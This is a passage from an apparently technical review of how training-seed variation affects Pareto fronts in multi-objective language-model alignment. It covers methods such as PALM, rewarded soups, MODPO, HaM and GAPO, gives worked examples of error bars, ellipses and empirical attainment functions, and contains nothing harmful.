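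The study finds a trade-off between decision quality and inspectable reasoning. Its best decision-maker produces no inspectable reasoning, and the models that do reason decide less well. Decision quality is measured by macro-F1, which gives speaking and staying silent equal importance. The main results are 0.536 before training, 0.520 with the accuracy reward and 0.549 with a version of the faithfulness reward. Mendi and Bent regard these differences as within the variation between runs. That is plausible, but their seed table cannot confirm it because it covers only the dependence gap. With only one axis repeated across seeds and only two rewards, there is no front to compare.

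### Thirty runs of an evolutionary search

Some methods produce a large set of trade-offs in one run, so each repeat produces another full set. *EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) starts from 32 LoRA adapters with small random values and scores each one for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. It then creates altered copies of the better adapters and repeats this for 50 generations. It divides the space of possible scores into 1,000 cells and archives one adapter for each cell the search reaches, typically 100 to 300 adapters.

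This experiment used 30 independent runs, many more than the others in this section. Its method covered a median of 82.5% of preference categories, against 70.0% for ORPO, a gradient-based method for training on preference data, and 30 runs were enough to rule out chance as an explanation for the difference. But coverage is a summary score and, like hypervolume, can stay the same while the front moves. The seed also determines the method's random changes to the adapters, so the variation between seeds may not resemble that of reinforcement learning.

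### How PALM chooses a few models

Kim and colleagues ask how many models a developer needs to keep so that every user finds one that suits their preference weights. Their algorithm, PALM (Portfolio of Aligned LLMs), trains models for different preference weights and keeps a few of them.

PALM starts with a grid of candidate preference weights. For two objectives, it sets one weight to 1 and gives the other the values 0, 0.2, and 0.2 multiplied repeatedly by 1.4 until it reaches 1. It divides each pair by its sum, so (1, 0.2) becomes about (0.83, 0.17), then repeats this with the objectives swapped. These settings, which Kim and colleagues used on one of their tasks, give a grid of 13 points.

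Training a model for every grid point would take a lot of compute, so PALM looks for points it can skip. It can easily calculate how well the existing models score at a new point by reweighting rewards it has already measured. It can't determine how well a model trained for that point would score, but it can calculate an upper limit. The best possible weighted sum of rewards is a convex function of the preference weights, so between two points with trained models, it never rises above the straight line joining the best values at those points.

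If the two outer models from seed 1 of the invented example, (0.8, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.8), are each the best possible for a user who cares about only one objective, then no model can score above 0.8 on either objective or have a weighted sum above 0.8 at equal preference weights. The better of the two reaches 0.55 at those weights. Because this gap is large, PALM trains a model for equal weights. If that model scores (0.5, 0.6), its weighted sum is also 0.55, so the run brought no improvement. PALM could not have known this beforehand, but the run lowered the upper limit, which PALM can now use to skip nearby points.

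Finally, PALM prunes the collection. It keeps the model that is good enough for the largest number of grid points, then the one that covers most of the remaining points, and continues until it has covered them all.

PALM calculates its upper limits as if each trained model were the best possible one for its preference weights, so the limits depend on the seed. If a run goes badly, the limit is too low, and PALM may skip a neighbouring point where another run would have helped. A better run raises the limit and can make the search continue.

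The uniform baseline trains models at evenly spaced preference weights, regardless of the measured scores. With two objectives, a set of three models uses the weights (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). Kim and colleagues compare this baseline with a PALM set of the same final size. PALM trains more models than it keeps, so the two methods use different amounts of training compute.

### The worst-case gap over several seeds

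For a given user, the loss from choosing within a small set is the relative difference between the best weighted score in the set and the score of a model trained for exactly that user's preference weights. If the specially trained model scores 0.60 and the best one in the set scores 0.57, the loss is 1 − 0.57/0.60 = 5%. The worst-case gap is the largest such loss over all test preference weights w:

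gap = max over w of [ 1 − (best score at w within the set) / (best score at w available) ]

Kim and colleagues measured it on two tasks with repeated training. RLVR-GSM consists of mathematics problems and has two objectives, brevity and helpfulness. A wrong answer gets no brevity reward, so the model can't gain by giving short but incorrect answers. They fine-tuned the full network with five seeds and used 20 test preference weightings. For HelpSteer, a collection of general prompts, they used four objectives (coherence, safety, code readability and a general quality score called Prometheus), trained LoRA adapters with three seeds, and used 50 test weightings. Lower gaps are better:

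| Task | Models kept | PALM: mean ± SD | PALM: range | Uniform: mean ± SD | Uniform: range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR-GSM | 1 | 0.0777 ± 0.0055 | 0.0698–0.0826 | 0.0961 ± 0.0132 | 0.0789–0.1121 |
| RLVR-GSM | 2 | 0.0247 ± 0.0106 | 0.0118–0.0373 | 0.1041 ± 0.0064 | 0.0973–0.1106 |
| RLVR-GSM | 3 | 0.0228 ± 0.0087 | 0.0118–0.0292 | 0.0447 ± 0.0065 | 0.0371–0.0515 |
| HelpSteer | 2 | 0.1755 ± 0.0253 | 0.1531–0.2029 | 0.4902 ± 0.0167 | 0.4753–0.5082 |
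| HelpSteer | 3 | 0.1422 ± 0.0427 | 0.1170–0.1915 | 0.3842 ± 0.0409 | 0.3372–0.4113 |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 0.1065 ± 0.0214 | 0.0818–0.1196 | 0.1589 ± 0.0218 | 0.1439–0.1840 |
| HelpSteer | 5 | 0.0677 ± 0.0121 | 0.0554–0.0795 | 0.1463 ± 0.0024 | 0.1439–0.1488 |

HelpSteer and RLVR-GSM use different reward scales. On HelpSteer, zero is the starting model's average reward, so a gap of 0.14 means losing 14% of the improvement over that model. On RLVR-GSM, rewards run from roughly 0 to 1 and the starting model already gets some reward, so the same loss tends to look smaller as a percentage.

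PALM has the lower mean in all seven rows, and in every row but the first, its worst seed beats the best uniform seed. Kim and colleagues selected PALM's settings for HelpSteer using only the first seed, which may make that seed look slightly too good. But the differences on HelpSteer are large, and the ranking of the two methods seems reliable for most set sizes.

Smaller differences are less certain. On RLVR-GSM, PALM's mean gap falls from 0.0247 with two models to 0.0228 with three. This change is less than a quarter of either standard deviation, too small to tell from five seeds whether the third model helps. PALM's gap also varies more relative to its mean than the uniform baseline's does in six of the seven rows. For two models on RLVR-GSM, the standard deviation is 43% of the mean for PALM and 6% for the baseline. This is partly because PALM's mean is much smaller, but the seed can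 also change which preference weights PALM trains on, which adds another source of variation.

The standard deviation can also hide how the seeds are distributed. With three seeds, the mean and the two extremes determine the middle value, so the gaps for PALM with three models on HelpSteer must have been about 0.117, 0.118 and 0.192. Two seeds gave nearly equal gaps and the third was much worse, the same pattern Kirouane and Petrocheilos found in their Greek reasoning runs. If such outliers are common, a researcher who runs one seed will usually see a typical result and occasionally a very misleading one.

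The number of models PALM needed to train also varied with the seed. With its strictest settings on RLVR-GSM, it trained 13, 10, 11, 12 and 6 models in the five runs, although all five used the same grid. Across the whole table, the number ranges from 3 to 13, but the lowest values are for sets of two models, where two of the runs used looser settings that stop the search earlier. PALM therefore had different collections of models to choose from across seeds, but it still beat the uniform baseline in most comparisons.

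### What the published error bars cover

Kim and colleagues computed the error bars in the study's main results by resampling the test preference weights 5,000 times. The error bars do not include variation between seeds.

It would be unfair to compare these bars directly with the seed deviations in the table above. The bars describe the uncertainty of an average over seeds, while the deviations describe single runs. Dividing each deviation by the square root of the number of seeds puts the two on the same footing. For PALM with three models on HelpSteer, 0.0427/√3 is about 0.025, roughly twice the 0.013 from the test weights. The same calculation for every PALM result gives:

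| Task | Models kept | Uncertainty from seeds | Uncertainty from test preference weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR-GSM | 1 | 0.0025 | 0.0042 |
| RLVR-GSM | 2 | 0.0047 | 0.0028 |
| RLVR-GSM | 3 | 0.0039 | 0.0060 |
| HelpSteer | 2 | 0.0146 | 0.0099 |
| HelpSteer | 3 | 0.0247 | 0.0127 |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 0.0124 | 0.0111 |
| HelpSteer | 5 | 0.0070 | 0.0057 |

Seeds contribute more uncertainty than the other source in five of the seven rows, including all four HelpSteer rows, which used only three seeds. If the two sources are independent, the total uncertainty for three models on HelpSteer is about 0.028, more than twice the published bar. This would not reverse the comparison with the uniform baseline, whose gap is 0.24 larger, but it could matter for two methods that are closer together.

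A worst-case gap depends on the single least favourable test weighting, and each resample misses that weighting about 36% of the time. The gaps in the main results and the seed table are averages over these resamples, so they are somewhat smaller than the worst loss Kim and colleagues observed. Resamples also can't include weightings missing from the original list, so the bars can't account for users who would fare worse than everyone in the test.

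### Why a stable gap does not mean a stable front

The worst-case gap compares models with each other, so it can stay the same while the whole front moves. Suppose the specially trained model scores 0.60 with one seed and the best model in the set scores 0.57. With another seed, every reward is a fifth lower, so the scores are 0.48 and 0.456. The gap is 5% both times, but users of the second set get much worse models.

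This cancellation happens if the specially trained models come from the same seed as the set. If all seeds share one group of reference models, a seed that lowers every reward increases the gap, but the gap alone doesn't show whether the front moved or PALM chose its preference weights badly.

The reference models' scores also depend on the training seed. If a reference run happens to go well, the set looks worse at that weighting. The gap is the largest loss over 20 or 50 weightings, so it tends to come from a weighting where chance made the set look worse. Part of the gap may therefore be seed noise, even if the set contains a nearly ideal model for everyone.

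The gap also measures each seed only at its worst weighting. Two seeds can both have a gap of 0.12 even if one serves users worst at the helpful end and the other at the harmless end. Measuring how far the front itself moves would require every model's separate reward scores under every seed, but the seed table gives only one number per set.

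## How many seeds do published fronts rest on?

Kim and colleagues repeated their training, but many well-known fronts come from papers that report no repeats. The papers that introduced rewarded soups (Rame and colleagues) and MODPO (Zhou and colleagues) don't state how many seeds were used for each point on their language-model fronts. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) doesn't either. Its method, HaM, trains several models jointly to cover as much area as possible. The table compares these papers with the two repeated experiments that come closest to a front. These examples are not a systematic sample, so they can't show how common each practice is.

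| Study | Training seeds per point | What the error bars show | Fronts drawn per seed | Hypervolume with a spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rame and colleagues, language tasks | Not stated | No error bars | No | No, single values |
| Rame and colleagues, image captioning | Two per endpoint, in one appendix plot | No error bars | Yes, in that plot | No, single values |
| Zhou and colleagues | Not stated | GPU hours only | No | No hypervolume |
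| Mukherjee and colleagues | Not stated | No error bars | No | No hypervolume values |
| Kim and colleagues | Three or five | Choice of test preference weights | No, one gap per seed | Worst-case gap instead, with a standard deviation over seeds |
| Zheng and colleagues | Three, for three of six points | Standard deviation over seeds | No | Separate failure rates instead |

"Not stated" doesn't necessarily mean one seed, because a paper can average over several without mentioning it. But a reader who sees a single front with no spread can't tell whether it did, and has to treat the front as a single run.

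### What "matches" means without a spread

Rame and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7b to write summaries, with one reward for completeness and another for faithfulness to the source. They write that the interpolated front "matches" the one from scalarised training, which takes more compute. The uncovered area, where lower is better, was about 8% larger for interpolation than for scalarised training on news articles (0.367 against 0.340) and less than 1% smaller on Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186).

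These gaps could be due to chance if the area varies enough between seeds. If the area has the same standard deviation, s, for both methods and the two fronts are independent, the difference between their areas has a standard deviation of √2·s. Chance alone would then produce a gap larger than 1.96 × √2 × s, or about 2.8s, in 5% of comparisons. The gap of 0.027 on news articles exceeds this threshold if s is below about 0.010, which is 3% of the area. The gap of 0.010 on Reddit posts exceeds it only if s is below 0.0036, or 0.3% of the area. The paper gives no estimate of s for either task.

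The same problem affects the claim that the methods match, because a small observed gap can hide a larger true one. If s were 0.02 on news articles, a 95% interval for the true difference would run from −0.028 to 0.082. Interpolation could be slightly better on average, or it could leave about a quarter more area uncovered. The results support only a more modest conclusion, that in these runs two fine-tuned models and their averages traced a front of roughly the same shape as a series of separately trained models, and neither method led on both datasets. This is still useful to a developer who can't afford the separate runs.

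The appendices contain one check with repeated training, in which Rame and colleagues trained an image-captioning network twice to raise BLEU1 and twice to raise ROUGE, two measures of word overlap with human-written captions. The seed controlled the order of the data and the random alterations to the images. They observed some randomness, but the interpolated models consistently scored above the straight line between the scores of the two models they combined. Interpolating between two runs with the same reward covered only a small part of the front, so those runs ended up close together compared with runs trained on different rewards.

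This supports the claim that interpolation produces a real range of trade-offs. It is much weaker evidence on whether interpolation matches scalarised training, because only the endpoint runs were repeated and the two captioning fronts had the same area, 0.140. Detecting a difference between such similar fronts requires far more precision than showing that a front is long. Results from a captioning network also provide little evidence about how much PPO varies on a seven-billion-parameter language model.

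Other parts of the paper could be mistaken for repeated training. For image generation, every model received the same starting noise for a given prompt, with a different noise seed for each prompt. This reduces noise in the comparison between finished models but does not affect variation between training runs. A plot for a simulated walking robot has "results' variance" in its caption, but the runs differ in their hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), not their seeds.

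Researchers can also end up basing explanations on small gaps. Rame and colleagues observe that interpolation did better against scalarised training when the two rewards were similar, such as two scores for the beauty of an image. It did worse when they added a detector of unsafe images, which tended to favour low-quality images. There is a theoretical reason to expect this, since their guarantee for interpolation weakens as the rewards' curvatures differ more. But without repeated runs, we can't tell how much of the experimental pattern comes from the rewards and how much from chance.

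### MODPO's claim to stability

Zhou and colleagues present MODPO as more stable than reinforcement learning. The "multiple training runs for each method" in their paper use different preference weights, six weightings for safety and four for long answers to questions. They do not describe any of these runs as repeats. The ± values in their results are for GPU hours, such as 4.0 ± 0.1 for one MODPO safety model and 13.8 ± 0.7 for one trained with reinforcement learning.

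The claim rests mostly on an argument about the method. MODPO trains its reward models beforehand, so it does not have to learn all the objectives at once. It also differs only slightly from DPO (direct preference optimisation), the single-objective method it extends. Earlier work presents DPO as a stable alternative to reinforcement learning, and Zhou and colleagues reason that MODPO is "arguably" more stable too.

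They offer two pieces of experimental support. The first is that MODPO's fronts are good, but a good front can still vary a lot between seeds. A jagged front would have been a warning sign, but they tested each model every tenth of an epoch and plotted only the results on the front, so the plots could hide a poor run. The second is a plot of accuracy on the training data, where MODPO's curve is as steady as DPO's. That plot leaves out reinforcement learning, and accuracy on preference pairs is not one of the scores on the front.

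A steady curve shows that one run is stable, but another run with a different seed could improve just as smoothly and end up at a different trade-off. MODPO may well be consistent across seeds too, because it learns from a fixed set of answers instead of the sampled answers that make reinforcement-learning runs diverge. Testing this would require training both methods several times at the same preference weights.

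Such a test needs more runs than a comparison of averages, because small samples estimate standard deviations poorly. With three runs per method and normally distributed scores, a two-sided F-test finds a difference at the 5% level only if one standard deviation is more than 6.2 times the other. With five runs, the ratio has to exceed 3.1. The standard deviations for Mendi and Bent's two rewards differed by a factor of 3.8, well below the 6.2 needed with three seeds.

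### Gaps that seem too large for chance

People usually defend a single run by arguing that the gap between methods is too large to be luck, and sometimes that is convincing. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B for helpfulness and harmlessness, and its main results give one value per method with no spread. On prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, its training dataset, a model trained only for helpfulness scored 9.52 on helpfulness and −11.77 on harmlessness, while one trained only for harmlessness scored −7.21 and 13.05. By the 2.8s rule above, the between-seed standard deviation would have to be about 6 points before even the smaller gap, in helpfulness, could plausibly be chance.

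The comparison with their own method, GAPO, is closer. GAPO builds on MGDA, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm. At each training step, MGDA calculates which direction of change would improve each objective, then looks for a combined direction that improves all of them. GAPO first rescales these directions, because otherwise an objective that has almost stopped improving can dominate the update. The main comparison covers two versions of GAPO, and these are the scores for the one that divides each direction by its length:

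| Test prompts | Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 |
| HH-RLHF | MGDA | 10.90 | 8.22 |
| HH-RLHF | GAPO | 12.56 | 9.82 |

GAPO dominates MGDA on both sets of prompts. On PKU-SafeRLHF, its helpfulness lead is only 0.14, which can be distinguished from chance only if the standard deviation between seeds is about 0.05 or less. Its harmlessness lead is 1.98, which could be distinguished from chance even with a standard deviation of 0.7. To dominate, GAPO must do at least as well as MGDA on both objectives and better on one, so the result is only as certain as the helpfulness comparison.

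The larger gaps on HH-RLHF are encouraging, but they do not replace a second seed. Li and colleagues trained only on PKU-SafeRLHF and tested the same models on both datasets, so a lucky training run for GAPO could have raised its scores on both.

### Many points from few runs

In scalarised training, a front with many points is somewhat like an experiment with many repeats, because each point comes from a separate training run. Suppose two equally good methods each train six models, one per preference weighting, and all the runs are independent. Each method has an even chance of leading at any given weighting, so the probability that one of them leads at all six is 1 in 32. A consistent lead is therefore evidence that the methods differ, even without repeated seeds. This evidence is weaker if the runs share a seed or a reward model, or if the researchers choose the best checkpoint from each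 run.

The argument doesn't work for parameter interpolation, because all the points come from the same two runs. Suppose each run's score on an objective has variance v. If each point on an eleven-point scalarised front comes from an independent run, the average score across the front has variance v/11. In the linear approximation, the average across an evenly spaced interpolated front equals the average of its two endpoints, which has variance v/2 and so a standard deviation about 2.3 times as large. The height of the whole front therefore varies more under interpolation, even though an individual interpolated point can vary less than a scalarised one, by the earlier variance formula.

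In a comparison between two such fronts, the interpolated front contributes about 85% of the variance. Repeating its two runs would reduce the uncertainty much more than repeating the other eleven, and would take less compute.

HaM produces even more points from a single run. Its models share one network and differ only in their final layer, or head, which turns the network's internal state into token probabilities. Each head gets a score between 0 and 1 for each objective, based on how likely it finds the training answers that have high rewards. For two heads with scores (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), training maximises

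x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ − min(x₁, x₂)·min(y₁, y₂)

This is the area of the two rectangles with their overlap counted once, so it is larger when the heads are good and differ from each other. Mukherjee and colleagues usually train five heads together, so a chance event that affects the shared network can affect all five.

They group 200 test prompts into clusters and plot a separate point for every combination of head and cluster. With ten clusters, five heads would give fifty points, all from one training run. Each point would average over only about twenty prompts, which increases evaluation error. Because the front keeps the best points, it partly reflects which groups of prompts are easy to answer well.

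The HaM paper compares HaM with scalarised training and with RiC (rewards in context), which writes reward values into the prompt. It ranks methods by counting how often one front dominates another, meaning that each point on the dominated front is dominated by at least one point on the other. Across four tasks and three model setups, HaM's front dominated RiC's in eight of twelve cases, with no reported case of the reverse. HaM's front also dominated that of scalarised training in eight of twelve cases.

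This is better evidence than a single plot, because different tasks and models need new training runs. If RiC and HaM were equally likely to dominate each other and the cases were independent, the probability of all eight favouring HaM would be 1 in 256. The cases are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than this. One of the three setups continues the training of another, so one lucky run could affect the results of both. The results support the claim that HaM is often better than RiC, but they do not show which individual plots would look the same with another seed.

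Mukherjee and colleagues do derive one measure of uncertainty for the hypervolume. It concerns the error from calculating the objective on a small batch of B training examples instead of the full dataset. With J objectives and K heads, this error is at most

JK·√( log(JK/δ) / (2B) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. For two objectives, five heads, their batch size of 8 and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 5.8. The hypervolume itself can't exceed 1, so the guarantee is empty at that batch size. Even a useful limit would describe the error at one step of training rather than the variation between finished fronts.

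Uncertainty can also pass from one paper to the next. Mukherjee and colleagues did not run rewarded soups, MODPO or multi-objective RLHF because an earlier study had found that RiC outperforms them. If another seed would have changed that ranking, their choice of baselines would have been wrong too, and they could not have detected the error from their own results.

### What repeated fronts would cost

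Limited compute is the most practical reason for using one seed. Rame and colleagues list a budget of 4,000 GPU hours for their language experiments, so five repeats of everything would take 20,000. A single comparison can take much less. By Zhou and colleagues' figures, six safety models take about 24 GPU hours with MODPO and 83 with reinforcement learning. Five seeds of both fronts would take about 534 GPU hours, or less than three days on the eight GPUs they used. Five seeds of their experiments on long answers, which cover three pairs of objectives with four weightings each, would take about two weeks on the same GPUs. Neither estimate includes the reward models or the evaluation.

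Using few seeds is harder to justify for methods that produce a whole front in one or two runs. An interpolated front with two objectives takes two runs, so five seeds take ten, one fewer than an eleven-point scalarised front takes for one seed. HaM needs only one run per seed, and most of its experiments used a model with 350 million parameters, which is small for a language model.

Repeats take even less computing outside language models. In the walking-robot experiment by Rame and colleagues, one fine-tuning run took 20 minutes, so thirty seeds for each of the two rewards would take 20 hours. The rewards there are also formulas based on speed and effort, so there is no reward model whose seed could shift the front. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), however, trains on recorded movements from six simulated environments.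 Repeating the training on the same recordings would leave out any variation in how the data was collected, just as repeating MODPO on the same preference pairs would.

Compute is a serious obstacle to repeating runs with the largest language models. In the code study by Zheng and colleagues, running three seeds for three rewards on the larger model took roughly 99,000 GPU hours. Their experiment used by far the most compute of any in the table, and it is one of the few with repeated runs.

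## How should seed variation be shown in a plot of two objectives?

The way a team plots results from several seeds determines which kinds of variation readers can see. Many researchers plot only a single run. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Search-Based Software Engineering for Software Product Lines*, Lopez-Herrejon, Linsbauer and colleagues (2014) criticise this habit in software engineering, where another run of the same randomised search could give a different front. They want plots to show the expected front and its variability, much as a mean and a standard deviation do for a single score.

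### Every seed's points

The simplest plot shows every model from every seed. In the invented example, that means nine points, with a colour for each seed and a marker shape for each preference weighting. A thin line through each seed's points shows the three fronts and where they cross.

The line for a front should run in steps along the edge of the region that the front matches or beats. A straight line from seed 1's model at (0.2, 0.8) to its model at (0.5, 0.6) passes through (0.35, 0.7), but no model from seed 1 scores that high on both objectives. A developer could make an intermediate model by interpolating between the two models' parameters, but would still have to measure its scores before plotting it.

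A line also implies that its points belong together. That is true if one run produced them all, and may be partly true if separate runs shared a seed. If all nine runs were independent, the lines would single out three of the 27 equally valid fronts, so it is better to omit the lines.

A plot with a separate point for every seed and preference weighting keeps all the scores, but it gets crowded. Two methods with ten seeds and eleven weightings produce 220 points. Readers tend to follow the outer edge of each method's points, which combines the best models from different seeds and makes the method look better than a typical run. The plot also mixes between-seed variation with evaluation error, because both move the points. A small cross in one corner can show the typical size of the evaluation error for comparison.

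### Bars and ellipses

A less crowded plot shows one mean point per preference weighting, with a horizontal bar for the spread in helpfulness and a vertical bar for the spread in harmlessness. With bars of one standard deviation, the points in the example are (0.2 ± 0.1, 0.8 ± 0.1), (0.5 ± 0.1, 0.57 ± 0.06) and (0.8 ± 0.1, 0.3 ± 0.1).

The caption has to define the error bars, because the same runs can look very consistent or very inconsistent depending on the type of bar. If the results from three seeds have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of the mean is 0.1/√3, or about 0.06, while a 95% confidence interval for the mean extends about 0.25 in each direction. The interval is that wide because three runs give such an uncertain estimate of the standard deviation.

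Bars also leave out the correlation between the objectives. The models leaning to harmlessness scored (0.2, 0.8), (0.3, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.7), so both scores rose and fell together. If they had scored (0.2, 0.8), (0.3, 0.7) and (0.1, 0.9), the mean and the bars would be identical, but the seed would only have moved the model along the front. For a user with preference weights w₁ and w₂, the weighted sum of the scores has a variance over seeds of

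w₁²·s₁² + w₂²·s₂² + 2·w₁·w₂·r·s₁·s₂

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two scores and r is their correlation. At equal preference weights, the original scores give the weighted sum a standard deviation of 0.1. The alternative scores give 0, so every seed would serve this user equally well.

A covariance ellipse around the mean point keeps the correlation. Let u be the distance from the mean in helpfulness, divided by s₁, and let v be the distance in harmlessness, divided by s₂. The ellipse consists of all the points where

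(u² − 2·r·u·v + v²) / (1 − r²) = c

With c = 1, the ellipse fits exactly inside the rectangle that the standard-deviation bars span. If the scores are normally distributed, this ellipse covers only about 39% of seeds. Covering a share p requires c = −2·ln(1 − p), which is 5.99 for 95%. This formula treats the mean, standard deviations and correlation as known, although they are estimates.

For the even weighting, r is about −0.87. The ellipse for c = 1 is long and thin, with half-lengths of 0.11 and 0.03, and slopes down to the right, which shows that most of the movement is along the front. For the other two weightings, r is 1, so the formula divides by zero and the ellipse shrinks to a line segment.

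Real scores rarely line up so perfectly, but an ellipse based on three seeds is often thin by chance. Even when two normally distributed scores are unrelated, three runs are more likely to produce a correlation near +1 or −1 than one near zero.

An ellipse can describe the spread of single runs or the uncertainty of their mean, and the caption should say which. The formula above is for the spread, which shows where another run might end up. For the mean of n seeds, one divides s₁ and s₂ by √n, so the ellipse gets smaller as the number of seeds grows. A 95% ellipse for the mean that allows for the estimated covariance also needs a larger value of c:

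c = 2·(n − 1)/(n − 2) · F

Here F is the 95th percentile of the F-distribution with 2 and n − 2 degrees of freedom. This gives c = 798 for three seeds, 25.5 for five and 10.0 for ten. For the even weighting, the correct ellipse from three seeds would extend about 1.8 in each direction along its longer axis, although all nine models score between 0.1 and 0.9. An ellipse from ten seeds with the same standard deviations and correlation would extend only 0.11. With three seeds, plotting the three points is more informative.

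Even a well-estimated ellipse covers only one preference weighting. A row of ellipses therefore doesn't show one seed's whole front, or whether a seed that did well at the harmless end did badly at the helpful end.

### Why the mean points don't form a typical front

Joining the mean points can produce a front that is smaller than every front it is meant to represent, so it is misleading to call the result the average front. In the example, the mean points are (0.2, 0.8), (0.5, 0.57) and (0.8, 0.3), and they enclose an area of 0.42 measured from (0, 0). The three original fronts have areas of 0.43, 0.44 and 0.45.

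The difference comes from the correlations that averaging removes. Each front's area is a sum of strips, and each strip's area is a width multiplied by a height. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance:

average of (width × height) = average width × average height + covariance

This covariance divides by n, not n − 1. In the last strip, seed 3 is wide and high (0.5 × 0.4), while seed 2 is narrow and low (0.1 × 0.2). The three areas average 0.103, but the mean width times the mean height is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The first strip loses another 0.007 in the same way and the middle strip loses nothing, for a total loss of 0.02.

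Averaging points across seeds can also overstate the area they enclose. Suppose a preference weighting produces a model at (0.2, 0.8) with one seed and at (0.8, 0.2) with another. Each model encloses an area of 0.16, but their mean, (0.5, 0.5), encloses 0.25. Plotting the mean would show a balanced model that neither seed produced.

The mean points also differ in how reliably training reaches them. In the example, two seeds have a model that matches or beats (0.2, 0.8), and two have one that matches or beats (0.8, 0.3), but only seed 1 has one for the middle point, (0.5, 0.57). A user's chance of reaching a target picked from this line therefore depends on where on the line it is.

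### The attainment function

The attainment function measures that chance directly. A front attains a goal z = (x, y) if at least one of its models scores at least x on the first objective and at least y on the second. For n seeds, the function is

α(z) = (number of seeds whose front attains z) / n

In the example, α(0.5, 0.5) is 2/3. Seed 1 attains the goal with its model at (0.5, 0.6), and seed 2 with its model at (0.6, 0.5). Seed 3 fails because its model at (0.4, 0.6) is not helpful enough and its model at (0.9, 0.4) is not harmless enough.

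*Extensible Logging and Empirical Attainment Function for IOHexperimenter* (2021) credits the idea to Grunert da Fonseca, Fonseca and Hall, who published it in 2001 as a way to assess optimisation algorithms that make random choices. The *empirical* attainment function is calculated from a finite number of runs and estimates the probability that a new run would attain the goal. Emmerich and Deutz (2025), in *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, describe it as a generalisation of the cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that a single random number falls at or below some value.

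A two-dimensional plot can show the function by shading each region according to the share of seeds that attain it, or by drawing the boundaries between the shades, which are called attainment surfaces. The 50% surface bounds the goals that at least half the seeds attain, and Lopez-Herrejon and colleagues compare it to a median. They suggest using the 25% and 75% surfaces as quartile fronts, with the region between them serving like an interquartile range. The 25% surface lies further out because fewer seeds have to reach it. Emmerich and Deutz therefore treat the lower levels as an optimistic view of the method and the higher ones as a pessimistic view. *Multi-objective analysis of computational models* (2015) calls the boundary of the goals that every run attains the "worst" surface, and the boundary of those that at least one run attains the "best".

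### Drawing the surfaces step by step

With two objectives, one can calculate all the surfaces by sorting:

1. List every helpfulness score that occurs in any seed's front.
2. For each of these scores, find each seed's highest harmlessness among the models that are at least that helpful. Enter 0, the reference value, if there are none.
3. Sort each row of results from highest to lowest. The highest value belongs to the surface for at least one seed, the next to the surface for at least two, and so on.
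4. Connect the values for each surface in steps.

For the example, this gives:

| Helpfulness of at least | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | At least one seed | At least two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
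| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

Half of three seeds is 1.5, so at least two seeds must reach a goal for it to count as inside the 50% surface. A surface has a corner wherever the next value in its column is lower. The 50% surface therefore has corners at (0.2, 0.8), (0.4, 0.6), (0.5, 0.5), (0.6, 0.4) and (0.8, 0.3).

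Each corner of the surface is a goal that a new run would have a reasonable chance of meeting or exceeding, and it need not match any trained model. In the example, no model scored exactly (0.5, 0.5) or (0.6, 0.4), so a developer can't deploy either one. A single run also won't necessarily attain all five corners, and in the example no seed does.

Each row covers a strip of width 0.1, so the area under a surface is a tenth of the sum of its column. The area is 0.56 for the surface for at least one seed, 0.43 for at least two and 0.33 for all three. The average of these areas is 0.44, the same as the average hypervolume of the three fronts. They match because sorting the heights in a row doesn't change their sum, so the three surfaces have the same total area as the three fronts, 1.32.

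The same argument works without strips. A front's hypervolume is the area of the goals it attains. Averaging over seeds weights each goal by the share of seeds that attain it, α(z), so the average hypervolume is the integral of α over the whole plot. *Using the Empirical Attainment Function for Analyzing Single-objective Black-box Optimization Algorithms* (López-Ibáñez, Vermetten and colleagues, 2024) proves this for curves that plot an algorithm's best result against its running time. It also points out that anyone who needs only the average area can store just one number per run. Computing the attainment function itself requires the scores of every model on every front.

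The surfaces show variation between seeds that the hypervolumes do not. The three hypervolumes lie within 0.02 of each other, but the outer surface encloses 0.56 and the inner surface 0.33, because different seeds perform best in different parts of the plot. No single seed achieved 0.56. Adding seeds can only move the outer surface further out, which biases it upward, and the inner surface further in. A band between the two surfaces therefore tends to be wider for a method with ten seeds than for the same method with three.

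### Surfaces when the runs are independent

An attainment function needs to know which models form a front. In scalarised training with independent runs, the labels "seed 1", "seed 2" and "seed 3" group the models arbitrarily, and the surfaces depend on that grouping. One can avoid this by considering all 27 combinations. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of runs for each preference weighting that attain a goal, the share of all combinations that attain it is

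1 − (1 − p₁)·(1 − p₂)·(1 − p₃)

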